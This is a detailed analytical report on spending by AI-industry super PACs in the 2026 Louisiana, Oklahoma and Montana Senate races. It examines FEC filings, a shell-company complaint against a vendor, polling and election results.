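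A committee has to state the purpose of each payment, but a few words are enough. The table covers $673,567, just under half of the $1.43 million American Mission spent on the three candidates by early July. The June figures for Hern come from American Mission, and the rest come from Tech Influence Watch's *Recent expenditures* (2026).

| Candidate | Date | Stated purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
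| Hern | 9 June | Media placement, text messages | $101,980 |
| Hern | 9 June | Media placement, media production | $118,636 |
| Letlow | 18 June | Media placement | $111,136 |
| Letlow | 25 June | Media placement | $88,913 |
| Hern | 2 July | Media placement, peer-to-peer texts | $252,901 |

The trackers that recorded the first $467,138 spent for Letlow and about $286,000 for Alme left out the purpose of the spending, which American Mission's original reports must state.

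"Media placement" means buying time or space for an ad, which could be on broadcast television, cable, streaming or a website. The filings therefore don show whether Leading the Future used the mix of channels it announced. Other committees are more specific. The rival network's Defending Our Values reported an $800,000 television buy for Hern and $8,000 for production, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. American Mission also combined ads and texts in two of its payments for Hern, so the cost of each is unknown, although in July it listed $48,952 for text messages and $7,500 for production on separate lines for Harriet Hageman in Wyoming.

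None of the five payments is listed as being for mail. American Mission probably sent none with this money, because it identifies mail in other races, including $363,000 for printing and postage in support of Andy Barr in Kentucky. However, some of the $753,000 for which the trackers give no purpose may have gone to mail.

The Hern payment of $118,636.11 equals $100,000 divided by 0.9, plus $7,525. An agency that keeps 10 per cent of the total price would charge $111,111.11 for $100,000 of advertising. The remaining $7,525 could be $7,500 for production, the same as for Hageman, and a $25 processing fee, which Think Big has paid separately at least once. The two Letlow payments fit the same formula, with $100,000 and $80,000 of advertising. This is an inference from arithmetic, but three matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. If it is right, someone earned about $31,000 in commission on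 these three payments, though the filings do not show who.

### Ads that leave out AI

No transcript or press description of American Mission's ads for Letlow, Alme or Hern has surfaced. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, last updated its ad library, *AI Super PACs* (2026), on 5 June, four days before Hern's first ads appeared. The project also warns that it cannot catalogue every digital ad.

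The best guide is American Mission's advertising in Texas before the March primaries. Its ad for the House candidate Chris Gober promoted him as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The ad did not mention AI, but it referred to technology investment in Texas that would help "defeat China". Another American Mission ad said Jessica Steinmann would "promote and advance American innovation", back the police and make life more affordable.

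Ads for Democratic candidates were similar. ArcaMax (2026) quotes an AI-funded ad that praised Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon for standing up to big drug companies and fighting for local jobs. Most ads from the AI super PACs avoid mentioning AI, according to the Tribune, which notes that polls show most voters are sceptical of AI and do not want data centres nearby.

American Mission had even more reason to follow this approach in the three Senate races, because Trump's endorsement was a simple message for Republican primary voters and required no explanation of a national framework. If the ads resembled the Texas ones, the candidates' victories don't show whether voters wanted federal law to override state AI laws. The candidates would probably still notice the help. Ian Vandewalker, a campaign finance expert at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Tribune that candidates usually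 do.

### Summit Ridge Media Group

Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, the payee in the June report on Hern, had already been named in a complaint to the FEC. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog group filed on 5 May, accuses American Mission and Think Big of using shell companies to hide whom they really pay. It alleges that Summit Ridge is American Mission's shell company and Lantern Production Consultants LLC is Think Big's.

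The complaint predates the Senate pledge, so it covers none of the money for Letlow, Alme or Hern. But Summit Ridge was American Mission's only vendor for independent expenditures through the end of April, and American Mission kept using it for Hern in June and for Hageman in late July. Summit Ridge was therefore very likely paid for the Letlow and Alme spending as well.

The Center's legal argument begins with a basic disclosure rule. A political committee has to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. Vendors often hire other companies, though, and a committee does not normally have to list those subcontractors. The FEC established this in a 1983 advisory opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, for three main reasons:

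- The vendor was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it.
- The two had negotiated at arm's length, meaning as independent businesses.
- The vendor did not have to devote its full efforts to the campaign and expected to have other clients.

The Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern do not meet these conditions, so American Mission and Think Big have to disclose the companies that actually did the work.

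Summit Ridge and Lantern both registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, ten weeks after American Mission registered with the FEC and fifteen days after Think Big did. Both companies use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, Summit Ridge in Reno and Lantern in Sparks. The Center found no website for either company and no sign that either advertises for business.

Summit Ridge and Lantern have no known clients outside the Leading the Future network. Summit Ridge works for American Mission and its Florida state committee, and Lantern works for Think Big. By the end of April, American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $4.15 million. The complaint gives this as 94.4 per cent of American Mission's spending, but its figures work out to 95.1 per cent because the lower percentage leaves out about $30,000 in overheads. Lantern had received 96.8 per cent of Think Big's spending by then.

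The range of services is also unusual for companies only a few months old. American Mission's payments to Summit Ridge covered television and digital ads, text messages, consulting and website work. Lantern's also covered polling, research and direct mail. One odd item is a $2,500 payment to Summit Ridge for a "bank fee". This is consistent with the Center's claim that Summit Ridge handles American Mission's payments, though a media company might also pass on a bank charge.

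### The defence and the missing evidence

The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they comply with campaign finance law, according to the abstract of Birnbaum (2026), *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*. The abstract gives no further explanation from them, but they have a reasonable legal defence.

Under the Mondale opinion, a committee can hire one company to run an advertising campaign and need not report that company's subcontractors. American Mission could argue that Summit Ridge is such a company. A young company with one main client may still do real work, and a mailing address does not show whether it has staff or where they are.

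A later case offers American Mission more support. Three FEC commissioners voted in 2022 to dismiss MUR 7784, a complaint about a pro-Trump committee. They reasoned that a committee must name a subcontractor only when the company it pays directly is "merely a conduit" for someone else. They also cited the Center's request for broader disclosure rules as a sign that the existing rules were unclear. The Center calls their reading legally flawed, and its lawsuit over the dismissal was still pending when it filed the new complaint.

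Even under that narrow reading, the Center could win if Summit Ridge only passes on money. American Mission has a much stronger case if Summit Ridge chooses and supervises the firms that make the ads. The probable 10 per cent commission does not show which role Summit Ridge plays, because it may keep the commission as payment for its work or pass it on to an undisclosed agency.

The complaint has no direct evidence on this point. It acknowledges that public records do not reveal whether Summit Ridge or Lantern has its own officers or employees. In the three main cases it cites as precedents, the FEC knew more about the people involved:

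- One of the two heads of a company that worked for Steve Stockman's congressional campaign also held a position in the campaign.
- Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, admitted routing payments through a media firm to hide his campaign's use of a company linked to the white supremacist David Duke.
- Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a vendor to pay an Iowa state senator who did no work for that vendor.

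The Center cannot point to a comparable admission or any known overlap in staff, and its evidence is circumstantial. But at this stage it only has to persuade the FEC that an investigation is justified. The matching registration dates, the lack of outside clients and the wide range of services seem sufficient for that, though they do not prove a violation.

### A complaint the FEC could not decide

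When this complaint arrived, the FEC had been unable to act on such complaints for a year because it had lost its four-commissioner quorum on 1 May 2025. Its staff could still receive complaints and recommend whether to investigate, as the FEC's *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026) explains, but the commission could not resolve enforcement cases. By spring 2026 it had 195 pending, according to NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026).

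CBS News reported in *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) that the FEC still had only two members in October. American Mission could therefore keep paying Summit Ridge until the vote without risking an FEC order to stop.

The law stays in force without a quorum, and the FEC can enforce it once enough commissioners return, according to the Congressional Research Service. The lack of a quorum therefore did not make the payments legal, and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. On 7 December the Senate was about to vote on a large group of nominees whose confirmation would restore the quorum, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The new commissioners would inherit the backlog, and any finding against American Mission would come too late for voters to use in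 the elections.

### What the names would reveal

The filings don't name the subcontractors, so readers cannot check whether a firm that worked on American Mission's ads for Letlow, Alme or Hern also worked for the candidate. Sharing a vendor is not illegal in itself, but the vendor can pass a campaign's plans to a super PAC. The Center lists this risk among the reasons for disclosing payees. There is no evidence of coordination in the three races, but the missing names make it harder to look for.

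Readers also cannot tell whether any of the money went back to the network's own strategists. Nothing suggests that Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory, worked on these races, but American Mission's reports would not show whether Summit Ridge had hired it.

The filings also don't show how much of the money paid for advertising that voters could see. American Mission spent about $747,000 on Gober through late February, but the tracking firm AdImpact put the cost of airing its ad for him at about $372,000, according to The Texas Tribune. Digital ads and texts probably account for some of the difference. The rest could be other ads, fees or airtime that AdImpact missed.

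The rival network discloses more about its vendors. For a House race in Utah, Defending Our Values reported paying SRCP Media for television ads and Advocacy Marketing for digital ads, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. But much of the network's money comes through a nonprofit with undisclosed donors.

The political files that broadcasters must post online under Federal Communications Commission rules are a starting point for identifying the firms behind American Mission's television ads, because they often name the agency that ordered the airtime.

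## Louisiana: Letlow's runoff against Fleming

Louisiana's Republican nomination was the only one of the three still in real doubt when American Mission's ads came out. Letlow had won the first round on 16 May by a wide margin but without a majority, so she faced Fleming again in a runoff on 27 June. Polls in the last two weeks showed a near tie, but she won by almost 14 points, so it is unclear how safe she was when the network started spending.

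### Who could vote

For most of the past fifty years, Louisiana put candidates of every party on a single ballot. A candidate who won a majority took the seat. Otherwise the top two went to a second vote, even if they belonged to the same party, as Ballotpedia's *Julia Letlow (R) defeated John Fleming (R) in the Republican primary runoff* (2026) explains. A 2024 law introduced closed party primaries from 2026 for certain offices, including the US Senate, according to the Louisiana Secretary of State's *Closed Party Primary Elections*.

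Under the new rules, registered Republicans and Democrats may vote only in their own party's primary. They make up about 72 per cent of the state's nearly 3 million voters, according to PAR Louisiana's *LA Closed Party Primary Guide Voters* (2026). The 27 per cent who belong to no party may choose either primary. No-party voters who took a Republican ballot in May could vote only in the Republican runoff, but Axios' *Louisiana voters head to the polls in Senate runoffs* (2026) notes that those who had skipped the May vote could choose either party's runoff in June. The general election is open to all voters.

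The change probably hurt Cassidy, who could no longer ask Democrats to help him survive a challenge from the right. It also made Trump's endorsement more valuable, because most primary voters were now registered Republicans.

### Cassidy's defeat

Letlow received 179,903 votes (44.8 per cent) on 16 May. Fleming received 113,437 (28.3 per cent) and Cassidy 99,496 (24.8 per cent). Mark Spencer, a businessman, received the rest.

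Trump had wanted Cassidy out since 2021, when Cassidy and six other Republican senators voted to convict him over the attack on the Capitol. After the result, Trump wrote that Cassidy's "disloyalty to the man who got him elected" had become legendary, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that Cassidy, a doctor, had also clashed with Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. over vaccines, although he had helped Kennedy win confirmation.

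Governor Jeff Landry began pressing Trump to support Letlow in 2025, according to *U.S. Rep. Julia Letlow, endorsed by Trump, wins the GOP primary* (Beaumont and Brook, 2026). But the Senate Republicans' national campaign committee initially backed Cassidy, according to Roll Call's *Trump-backed Julia Letlow wins GOP Senate runoff in Louisiana* (2026).

### Fleming's campaign

Fleming was hard to attack from the right. He had spent eight years in Congress, where he helped found the House Freedom Caucus, a group of very conservative Republicans. He then held several posts in Trump's first administration, ending as deputy chief of staff. His ads described him as MAGA "long before it was cool". He told voters that Landry's allies in the White House had kept him from reaching Trump to ask for an endorsement. He had also lent his campaign more than $11 million of his own money, according to *Julia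 Letlow Wins Big* (Cunningham, 2026).

Fleming's main issue was carbon capture, which involves piping carbon dioxide from industrial plants and injecting it underground. The planned pipelines had angered rural communities and split the state's Republicans. Fleming argued that they violated landowners' property rights and that the federal subsidies were a waste, and he criticized both Letlow and Landry over the issue. *Letlow Wins Louisiana Senate Runoff* (Ellis, 2026) reports that carbon capture dominated much of the advertising and that many analysts thought it was winning him votes. Cunningham thought it was the wrong issue for a Senate candidate, since the state legislature, the governor and the courts would settle it.

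The carbon capture industry had a reason to want Fleming beaten. On 20 April, Landry met about 15 of its executives at the Governor's Mansion, where they heard a pitch to raise $1.5 million against Fleming. This account comes from an unnamed attendee in a Times-Picayune article, which Koenig quotes in *Jeff Landry’s Allies and the Dark Money Battle Over Louisiana’s Senate Runoff*. Landry confirmed the meeting but would not discuss it.

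The rest of the campaign was more personal. Fleming's ads brought up the support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that Letlow had expressed in 2020 while interviewing to become a university president. In 2026 she said she opposed them. Ads against Fleming focused on his age, nearly 75, and on his part-time consulting for a Washington lobbying firm while he was state treasurer (LaRose, Muller and Plunk, 2026, *Letlow rides Trump endorsement to US Senate GOP ticket win*). Fleming complained about "dark money" and about attacks on his immigration record (ABC News, 2026, *Trump-endorsed Louisiana Rep. Letlow defeats Fleming in competitive GOP Senate runoff*). Some of the state's most prominent Republicans criticised one of his ads against Letlow (Mckendry, 2026, *Fleming in more hot water with state Republicans over latest ad*).

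### AI in the campaign

AI came up in the runoff in June, when Fleming reposted an AI-generated clip in which Letlow appeared to say she had supported DEI because she "didn't know any better". The clip also referred to her husband, who had died of complications from COVID-19. Letlow called sharing it "disgraceful and indefensible", and Fleming replied that he had not made it. In late October, a super PAC supporting Letlow released a "digitally altered" ad against her Democratic opponent, according to Paterson (2026), in *Pro-Letlow PAC releases 'digitally altered' ad targeting Democrat Jamie Davis*.

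Neither Beaumont and Brook nor LaRose and colleagues describe AI regulation as an issue in their reports on the runoff. Neither report gives Fleming's views on AI or data centres, though he may have stated them elsewhere, so it is unclear whether Leading the Future had a policy reason to prefer Letlow. Her position was friendly to the industry. She had called Meta's data centre in Richland Parish a "game changer for Northeast Louisiana" and argued for fewer regulatory barriers, according to jaeger (2026), in *Letlow Super PAC Boosted By Lobbyists & Dark Money*.

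Jamie Davis, a farmer who won the Democratic runoff on the same night Letlow won hers, wanted a moratorium on new AI data centres. The network therefore had a stronger policy reason to help Letlow against him in November than it is known to have had to help her against Fleming in June.

### Polls that disagreed from the start

| Dates | Pollster | Letlow | Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–19 May | Harper Polling | 52% | 35% |
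| 18–19 May | JMC Analytics | 45% | 44% |
| 24–26 May | Kaplan Strategies | 52% | 37% |
| 15–16 June | BDPC | 40% | 38% |
| 21–22 June | JMC Analytics, for Fleming's campaign | 40% | 45% |
| 23–24 June | Quantus Insights | 48% | 45% |
| 27 June | Result | 56.9% | 43.1% |

Ellis describes Letlow starting far ahead and Fleming appearing to catch up. But he leaves out the first JMC poll, which Central City News' *Dr. John Fleming, Julia Letlow Race Appears Neck and Neck* (2026) reported in detail. That poll had Letlow ahead by one point on the same two days that Harper had her ahead by 17. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large, so the two firms must have made quite different assumptions about who would vote. Some of the apparent tightening therefore came from a change in which firms were polling.

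Some of Fleming's gain in the polls may have been real. JMC, BDPC and Quantus each polled his match-up with Letlow at least twice between late April and the runoff, and all three found him gaining. Letlow's lead fell from 11 points in late April to two in mid-June in BDPC's polls, and from five points in early May to three in Quantus's. JMC first found Letlow ahead by one point and later found Fleming ahead by five.

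American Mission's first ads for Letlow probably appeared around 12 June, before all three of the June polls. They were well timed to reach early voters. By the end of early voting on 20 June, about a third of those who took part in the two parties' runoffs had voted. The ads bought with American Mission's last payment, on 25 June, could influence only people voting on election day.

Trump also repeated his endorsement of Letlow when early voting began, held a telephone rally for her on 25 June, and posted in support of her again the following night. If Letlow did recover in the final days, his appeals are at least as likely an explanation as the ads, which reached voters at the same time.

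### American Mission among the other spenders

The largest outside spender on Letlow's side was the Accountability Project, a super PAC that campaigned mainly against Fleming. Cunningham, citing FEC records, puts its independent expenditures at $5.9 million. He treats it as separate from a pro-Letlow super PAC that spent about $4 million after the May primary, according to the ad-tracking firm AdImpact. The two are probably the same group, because Beaumont and Brook describe the super PAC tracked by AdImpact as the biggest spender of the runoff, with a final figure of $4.1 million, and no other group of that size is known to have supported Letlow. If so, adding the two sums would count most of the money twice.

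The Accountability Project had close ties to Letlow and Landry. By Koenig's reading of the filings, its biggest donor was Hope in Action PAC, which gave more than $3 million between April and June. Business Report's *Cassidy campaign files FEC complaint against Letlow* lists Hope in Action as part of Letlow's fundraising network. Most of the spending went through People Who Think, a firm run by Landry's political consultant Jay Connaughton. Koenig, whose opinion piece criticizes Landry and his allies, acknowledges that the arrangement was legal.

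Another group with a possible link to the technology industry, Save American Freedom, spent more than $520,000 supporting Letlow before the May primary. It received $470,000 from a nonprofit called Commonsense Policy In Action. Two of the three people who registered the nonprofit are lobbyists whose clients include Meta. Jaeger found no evidence that Meta was among the nonprofit's undisclosed donors. The lobbyists have also worked for oil, gas and plastics companies, which could have had their own reasons to support Letlow.

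Louisiana Freedom Fund (2026) reported $901,866 in spending against Letlow on 2 February, and its 30 March report lists another $505,468. Someone searching the filings for Letlow could mistake this for support, because a committee names the same candidate whether it is helping or attacking her.

The fund supported Cassidy. Its first ad, as described by Louisiana Radio Network, called Letlow a "liberal" and accused her of voting with President Biden more often than the state's other House Republicans. Business Report's *Cassidy-Letlow battle heats up as qualifying for primary nears* and the Bill Cassidy campaign's *Cassidy’s Largest Fundraising Quarter Yet* both identify the fund as pro-Cassidy. By 28 March the fund had spent $7.45 million on the Senate primary that year. That total would include any ads praising Cassidy, so not all of it necessarily paid for attacks on Letlow.

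| Group | Side | Reported spending | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana Freedom Fund | For Cassidy, against Letlow | $7.45 million | January to 28 March |
| Accountability Project | For Letlow, against Fleming | $5.9 million | By late June |
| American Mission | For Letlow | $667,187 | About 12 June to 25 June |
| Save American Freedom | For Letlow | More than $520,000 | Before 16 May |
| Fellowship PAC | For Letlow | $350,000 | By 23 July |

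American Mission supplied about 9 per cent of the $7.4 million that the four groups on Letlow's side spent. Its true share was probably lower, because that total excludes MAGA Energy, a second group for which Landry raised money to attack Fleming. American Mission mattered more in the runoff. Letlow and Fleming each spent roughly $1 million on advertising after 16 May, by AdImpact's count, and American Mission's ads and fees were equal to about two thirds of that amount. But the Accountability Project spent around six times as much as American Mission in those weeks.

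Fleming had no comparable outside help. Cunningham writes that outside spending totaled close to $10 million and that the vast majority of it went against Fleming. That total must cover only part of the race, because it cannot include the Louisiana Freedom Fund's $7.45 million, most of which was probably spent against Letlow.

### Why Letlow won

Letlow won the runoff by 180,002 votes to 136,591. She received only 99 more votes than in May, while Fleming received 23,154 more. Most of Cassidy's supporters seem to have stayed home or moved to Fleming, although the totals don't show how individuals voted. Fleming had trailed Letlow by 66,466 votes in May, so he needed far more of Cassidy's supporters to win.

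Analysts disagreed even about turnout. In *Despite lower turnout, Letlow forges victory* (2026), Sadow writes that he expected low turnout to help Fleming. He reasoned that many of Letlow's May voters had voted only to remove Cassidy, and that in much of the state the Senate runoff was the only contest on the ballot. Landry had postponed the House primaries after a Supreme Court ruling on the state's congressional map. Sadow estimated from the early vote that Republican turnout would fall by about a third.

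Ellis considered turnout unusually high and thought this probably helped Letlow. The final count supports him on turnout, as the Republican runoff drew 79 per cent as many voters as the primary, compared with a typical 50 to 67 per cent. Early votes had fallen by a third, but that figure combined both parties, and Democratic turnout fell much more than Republican turnout.

It is less clear whether high turnout helped Letlow. Both men's arguments depend on what Cassidy's voters wanted, and Sadow assumed most would prefer Letlow as the more moderate candidate. But in Harper Polling's *2026 Louisiana Senate Primary Runoff Poll* (2026), 63 per cent of likely runoff voters who disapproved of Trump supported Fleming and 19 per cent supported Letlow. If Cassidy's voters felt the same way, higher turnout among them would have helped Fleming, which fits his larger gain in votes.

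Commentators also disagreed about how much Trump's endorsement explained Letlow's victory. Crampton (2026), in *Trump-backed Letlow wins Louisiana Senate primary*, describes the runoff as a referendum on MAGA credentials, and Letlow gave Trump "full credit" for her win. Cunningham argues that the endorsement explains her 45 per cent in May but not fully her win in June, which he also credits to Landry's political organization, Fleming's own mistakes and the money spent against him. He thinks the negative ads were meant to keep Fleming's weaker supporters at home. If so, they had limited success, since Fleming received a fifth more votes in June than in May. Sadow puts more weight on geography, because Letlow did better in her own district than Fleming did in his former one and also won most of southern Louisiana. But he agrees that negative advertising hurt Fleming.

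Trump's support did not guarantee victory that month, as his candidates for governor lost primaries in Iowa and Georgia. But Letlow also had a large early lead. Harper's poll from 18 and 19 May had her ahead by 58 to 42 per cent excluding undecided voters, about one point from the final result. It was finished before Leading the Future endorsed her and more than three weeks before American Mission's first ads. The simplest reading is that Letlow was already comfortably ahead in May, and that the June polls were either wrong or reflected a temporary dip.

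On 3 November Letlow beat Davis by 746,466 votes to 720,516, although many people had expected her to win by double digits, as Gallinaro (2026) reported in *Closer than you think*. Robert Hogan, a political scientist at Louisiana State University, attributed the narrow margin to Trump's weak approval ratings and worries about the economy.

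## Oklahoma and Montana: two favourites backed by Trump

Hern and Alme won their nominations much more easily than Letlow did. In both states a senator gave up the seat in March, Trump quickly endorsed a successor, and no other well-known Republican entered the primary. In the general election, Hern's Democratic opponent had almost no money, while Alme faced an independent who raised more than he did.

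### The vacancy in Oklahoma

On 5 March 2026 Trump announced that Mullin would replace Kristi Noem as secretary of homeland security. He endorsed Hern for Mullin's Senate seat eight days later, before the Senate had confirmed Mullin. Governor Kevin Stitt then appointed Alan Armstrong, an energy executive, to fill the vacancy. Oklahoma law bars an interim appointee from seeking the full term, so Hern had no incumbent to beat.

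Trump's endorsement kept Hern's most serious potential rivals out of the race, according to The Canadian Press' *Gentner Drummond, Mike Mazzei advance to Oklahoma GOP runoff for governor* (2026). Stitt might have been one of them, since term limits were forcing him out as governor. But he had quarrelled with Trump over invitations to White House events, and Trump had called him a "RINO" (Republican in Name Only). Representative Stephanie Bice and Lieutenant Governor Matt Pinnell didn't run either.

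Hern may have been the favourite even without Trump's endorsement. Pulse Decision Science, a Republican polling firm, tested him against two possible rivals between 7 and 9 March, after the news about Mullin but before the endorsement. He led Stitt by 52 to 40 per cent and Bice by 49 to 37. A 12-point lead in the first week of a race can disappear, so the endorsement still mattered. He also had $8.2 million in campaign cash at the end of March.

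Four other Republicans filed: Ty England, a country singer; William Sean Buckner, an Air Force veteran; Brian Ragain, a retired firefighter and paramedic; and Nick Hankins, a business software developer. On 16 June Hern won 267,222 votes, or 69.8 per cent, and England came second with 13.5 per cent. Hern needed a majority to avoid an August runoff and exceeded that by about 75,700 votes.

Hern told reporters that he had won so heavily because he had spent about 30 of the previous 103 days travelling the state (Tulsa Flyer, 2026). The Canadian Press instead treated the result as evidence of Trump's power to choose Republican nominees.

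The governor's race on the same ballot suggests that the timing of Trump's endorsement mattered. His early endorsement of Hern kept the Senate field from becoming crowded. In the governor's race, he backed Mike Mazzei, a former state senator, only in May, when several prominent Republicans were already running. ABC News' *Oklahoma begins choosing a new US senator and governor in crowded primary* (2026) called that contest the bigger test of Trump's influence. The late endorsement helped Mazzei, but he still had to beat Attorney General Gentner Drummond in a runoff.

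American Mission's ads for Hern first appeared a week before the primary. His campaign had $6.8 million on 27 May, according to PBS, so the $220,617 that American Mission spent in June equalled about 3 per cent of his available cash. A JMC Analytics poll on 2 and 3 June had found Hern at 41 per cent and England at 8, with 44 per cent undecided. Among voters who had picked a candidate, Hern had 73 per cent, slightly more than he won two weeks later. The poll came before American Mission's ads but probably after the first ads from the rival AI network, so it can't show how he would have done without any AI money.

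### Why both AI networks backed Hern

Defending Our Values, a super PAC in the Public First network, reported its spending on Hern on 11 May, eleven days before Leading the Future endorsed him. In the filings that *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* logged up to 22 June, he is the only candidate whom super PACs from both networks supported.

Public First has not publicly explained the choice, as far as is known. According to the tracker's summary, Transformer's report on the spending described Hern as the strong favourite, which suggests a motive.

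His record on AI doesn't offer a better explanation, since his vote for the moratorium went against Public First's aims. He may have given the group private assurances, or it may have given little weight to a vote on such a large package. The network's support for Marsha Blackburn is easier to explain, because she had led the effort to remove the moratorium from the same bill. The network later endorsed her for governor of Tennessee and ran a six-figure issue ad.

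Public First also had a broader reason to seek Republican allies. By 22 June its super PAC for Democrats had spent $10.8 million supporting Bores in New York, more than half of the $18.9 million the tracker recorded for the whole network. A group that spends so heavily on one Democrat could easily lose the trust of Republicans in Congress, and any federal AI law will probably need votes from both parties in the Senate. Helping a Republican who was about to become a senator was a fairly cheap way to reduce that risk.

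Leading the Future may have backed Hern for defensive reasons. If it had stayed out, Hern would have entered the Senate with $808,000 in help from its main opponent and none from Leading the Future. The order of events fits this explanation, but Leading the Future was endorsing Trump's candidates in several states that month and might have chosen Hern anyway.

The two networks' goals also conflict less over a candidate than over a bill. Even Public First's Brad Carson could accept a comprehensive federal law that overrides state laws, so both sides have reason to want to be heard when Congress writes one. They disagree about what it should contain, and Hern had not taken a public position on most of those questions. This was convenient for Hern, who received help from both groups without having to choose between them.

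### Hern's general election

American Mission's second round of ads for Hern began on 2 July, before the Democrats had chosen his opponent. N'Kiyla Jasmine Thomas, a nurse, had led their primary with 45 per cent to 24 for Jim Priest, a lawyer, according to News From The States' *Voters thin out Oklahoma's crowded federal races, send two contests to runoffs*. She won the nomination in the runoff on 25 August.

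It is hard to see what electoral purpose those ads served. The Washington Examiner's *GOP's Kevin Hern wins Oklahoma Senate primary to replace Mullin* (2026) reported on the night that Hern's primary win had all but ensured his victory in November. He could easily pay for any early advertising needed to introduce him to voters who had skipped the primary. American Mission may have planned the spending before 16 June in case he needed a runoff; otherwise, the ads were most likely meant for Hern himself to see.

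By 14 October Hern's campaign had raised $10.9 million, about 94 times the $116,000 raised by Thomas's. Tomlinson (2026) also noted the gap in *Hern takes Senate race in Oklahoma as Tedford wins House seat*. The only public poll of the race, from early August, had Hern ahead by 49 to 25 per cent.

On 3 November Hern won by 639,860 votes to 439,522, or 57.2 to 39.3 per cent, with three minor candidates sharing the rest. The margin of almost 18 points was comfortable but smaller than Republicans usually manage in Oklahoma, and Hern's share was 4.6 points lower than Mullin's in 2022. Siatkowski, Viriyapah and colleagues (2026) reported in *Oklahoma Election Results* that Republicans held the state in 2026 against a national swing to the Democrats. Hern still did better than Mazzei, who won the governorship by six points.

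Hern reached the Senate before Letlow or Alme. Stitt had said that Armstrong would serve until 3 January, but under state law an appointment ends once officials certify the November result. Hern took the oath before the start of the six-year term that begins in the new year, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Kevin Hern sworn in early as Oklahoma's newest senator*.

### The last-minute switch in Montana

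Montana candidates had until 5 p.m. on 5 March to file for the June primaries. Alme, then the US attorney for Montana, filed at 4:52. Daines withdrew at 4:55. At 5:02, when no one else could enter, he announced his withdrawal and endorsed Alme. Trump, who had endorsed Daines, soon backed Alme too.

Members of both parties criticized the manoeuvre. Public Domain's *Super PAC With Ties To Anti-Federal Land Movement* reported that some called it a "backroom deal" that avoided a competitive primary. Seth Bodnar, the independent candidate and a former president of the University of Montana, said that "D.C. insiders tried to rig this election" by installing a handpicked candidate, Fox News reported. The state Republican Party responded by refusing to endorse anyone in the federal races, saying it supported a competitive process in which voters choose their nominee.

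The timing also hurt Democrats. A well-known Democrat who had been unwilling to challenge a sitting senator might have run for an open seat, but by the time anyone knew the seat was open, the deadline had passed. Bodnar had announced his campaign the day before. As an independent, he could still get on the ballot by collecting signatures. He needed 13,327, and election officials accepted 21,284.

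Alme responded on primary night by claiming a mandate from the voters. *Republican Kurt Alme cruises to Senate primary win* (Hansen and Drew, 2026) reports that he said Montanans had "made clear" their support for conservative policies on border security, gun rights and other issues. The result gives him some support, since voters had two other Republicans to choose from and preferred Alme by more than three to one. But it doesn't answer the main complaint, that stronger candidates never had the chance to file.

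Alme won 76.1 per cent of the vote on 2 June, with 128,716 votes. Lee Calhoun, a mechanical engineer, received 14.1 per cent, and Charles WalkingChild, who had run for the Senate in 2024, received 9.7 per cent. The race was called for Alme at 8:23 p.m., faster than any other contested federal primary in the state. He had polled at 73 per cent in a Rutgers-Eagleton poll about four weeks before the primary.

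### Outside money in the Democratic primary

The most expensive contest in Montana that spring was the Democratic Senate primary, even though Alme was favoured to win the seat. Outside groups spent more than $5 million on the primary, according to Everett (2026), in *Why groups are spending big in Montana's Democratic Senate primary*. Both parties already regarded the Senate race as a contest between Alme and Bodnar, but it was unclear whether a Democrat would stay in and split the vote against Alme.

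Republicans suspected that Alani Bankhead, an Air Force officer, would win the nomination and then withdraw in favour of Bodnar. They preferred Reilly Neill, a former state legislator, because they expected her to stay in the race. More Jobs, Less Government, a super PAC aligned with Daines, therefore ran ads that called Neill "too liberal" and said Bankhead would work with Trump. These messages favoured Neill among Democratic primary voters, although they would have favoured Bankhead in a general election.

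FEC filings can be misleading about whom a group wanted to win. More Jobs, Less Government reported its ads as supporting Bankhead, although Everett says their purpose was to defeat her. Committees label their own ads, and nobody checks the label against the ad before it appears in the totals.

On the other side, Progressive Vet PAC spent $592,000 on mail for Bankhead in May. She had raised less than $24,000 by the middle of that month. One Democratic candidate for the House suggested that the group was trying to help Bodnar, in the hope that Bankhead would withdraw. Bankhead won by 43.6 to 33.0 per cent. Asked whether she would drop out, she said "not only no, but hell no". She stayed in, so the Republicans who had tried to stop her still got the three-way race they wanted.

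### What American Mission's money could do for Alme

American Mission's $286,000 of ads probably ran around 25 May, eight days before the primary, when Alme led by 58 points in the latest poll. If so, he didn't need them to win the nomination. They may have had some value for November, because few voters knew him and his campaign had spent only $261,875 by 13 May, less than American Mission spent on him.

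If the ads ran in mid-June instead, they can only have been for the general election, and that would have been a more useful time to help Alme. He led his nearest rival by 16 to 23 points in four polls of the three-way race that month. But two polls by Democratic firms left out Bankhead, and in those Alme led Bodnar by two points in one and tied with him in the other. Bankhead had until 10 August to withdraw, and ads in June could have strengthened Alme in case she did.

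However, a group worried about losing the seat would probably have spent on it again. No later payment from American Mission for Alme is known, even though Bodnar gained ground during the autumn and a Democratic firm's October polls put him narrowly ahead. The network also spent considerably more on Hern, who had 94 times as much money as his opponent, than on Alme, whose main opponent, Bodnar, had raised $4.9 million by 14 October to Alme's $3.0 million. If Leading the Future had wanted to change who won, it would have done better to spend more on Alme than on Hern.

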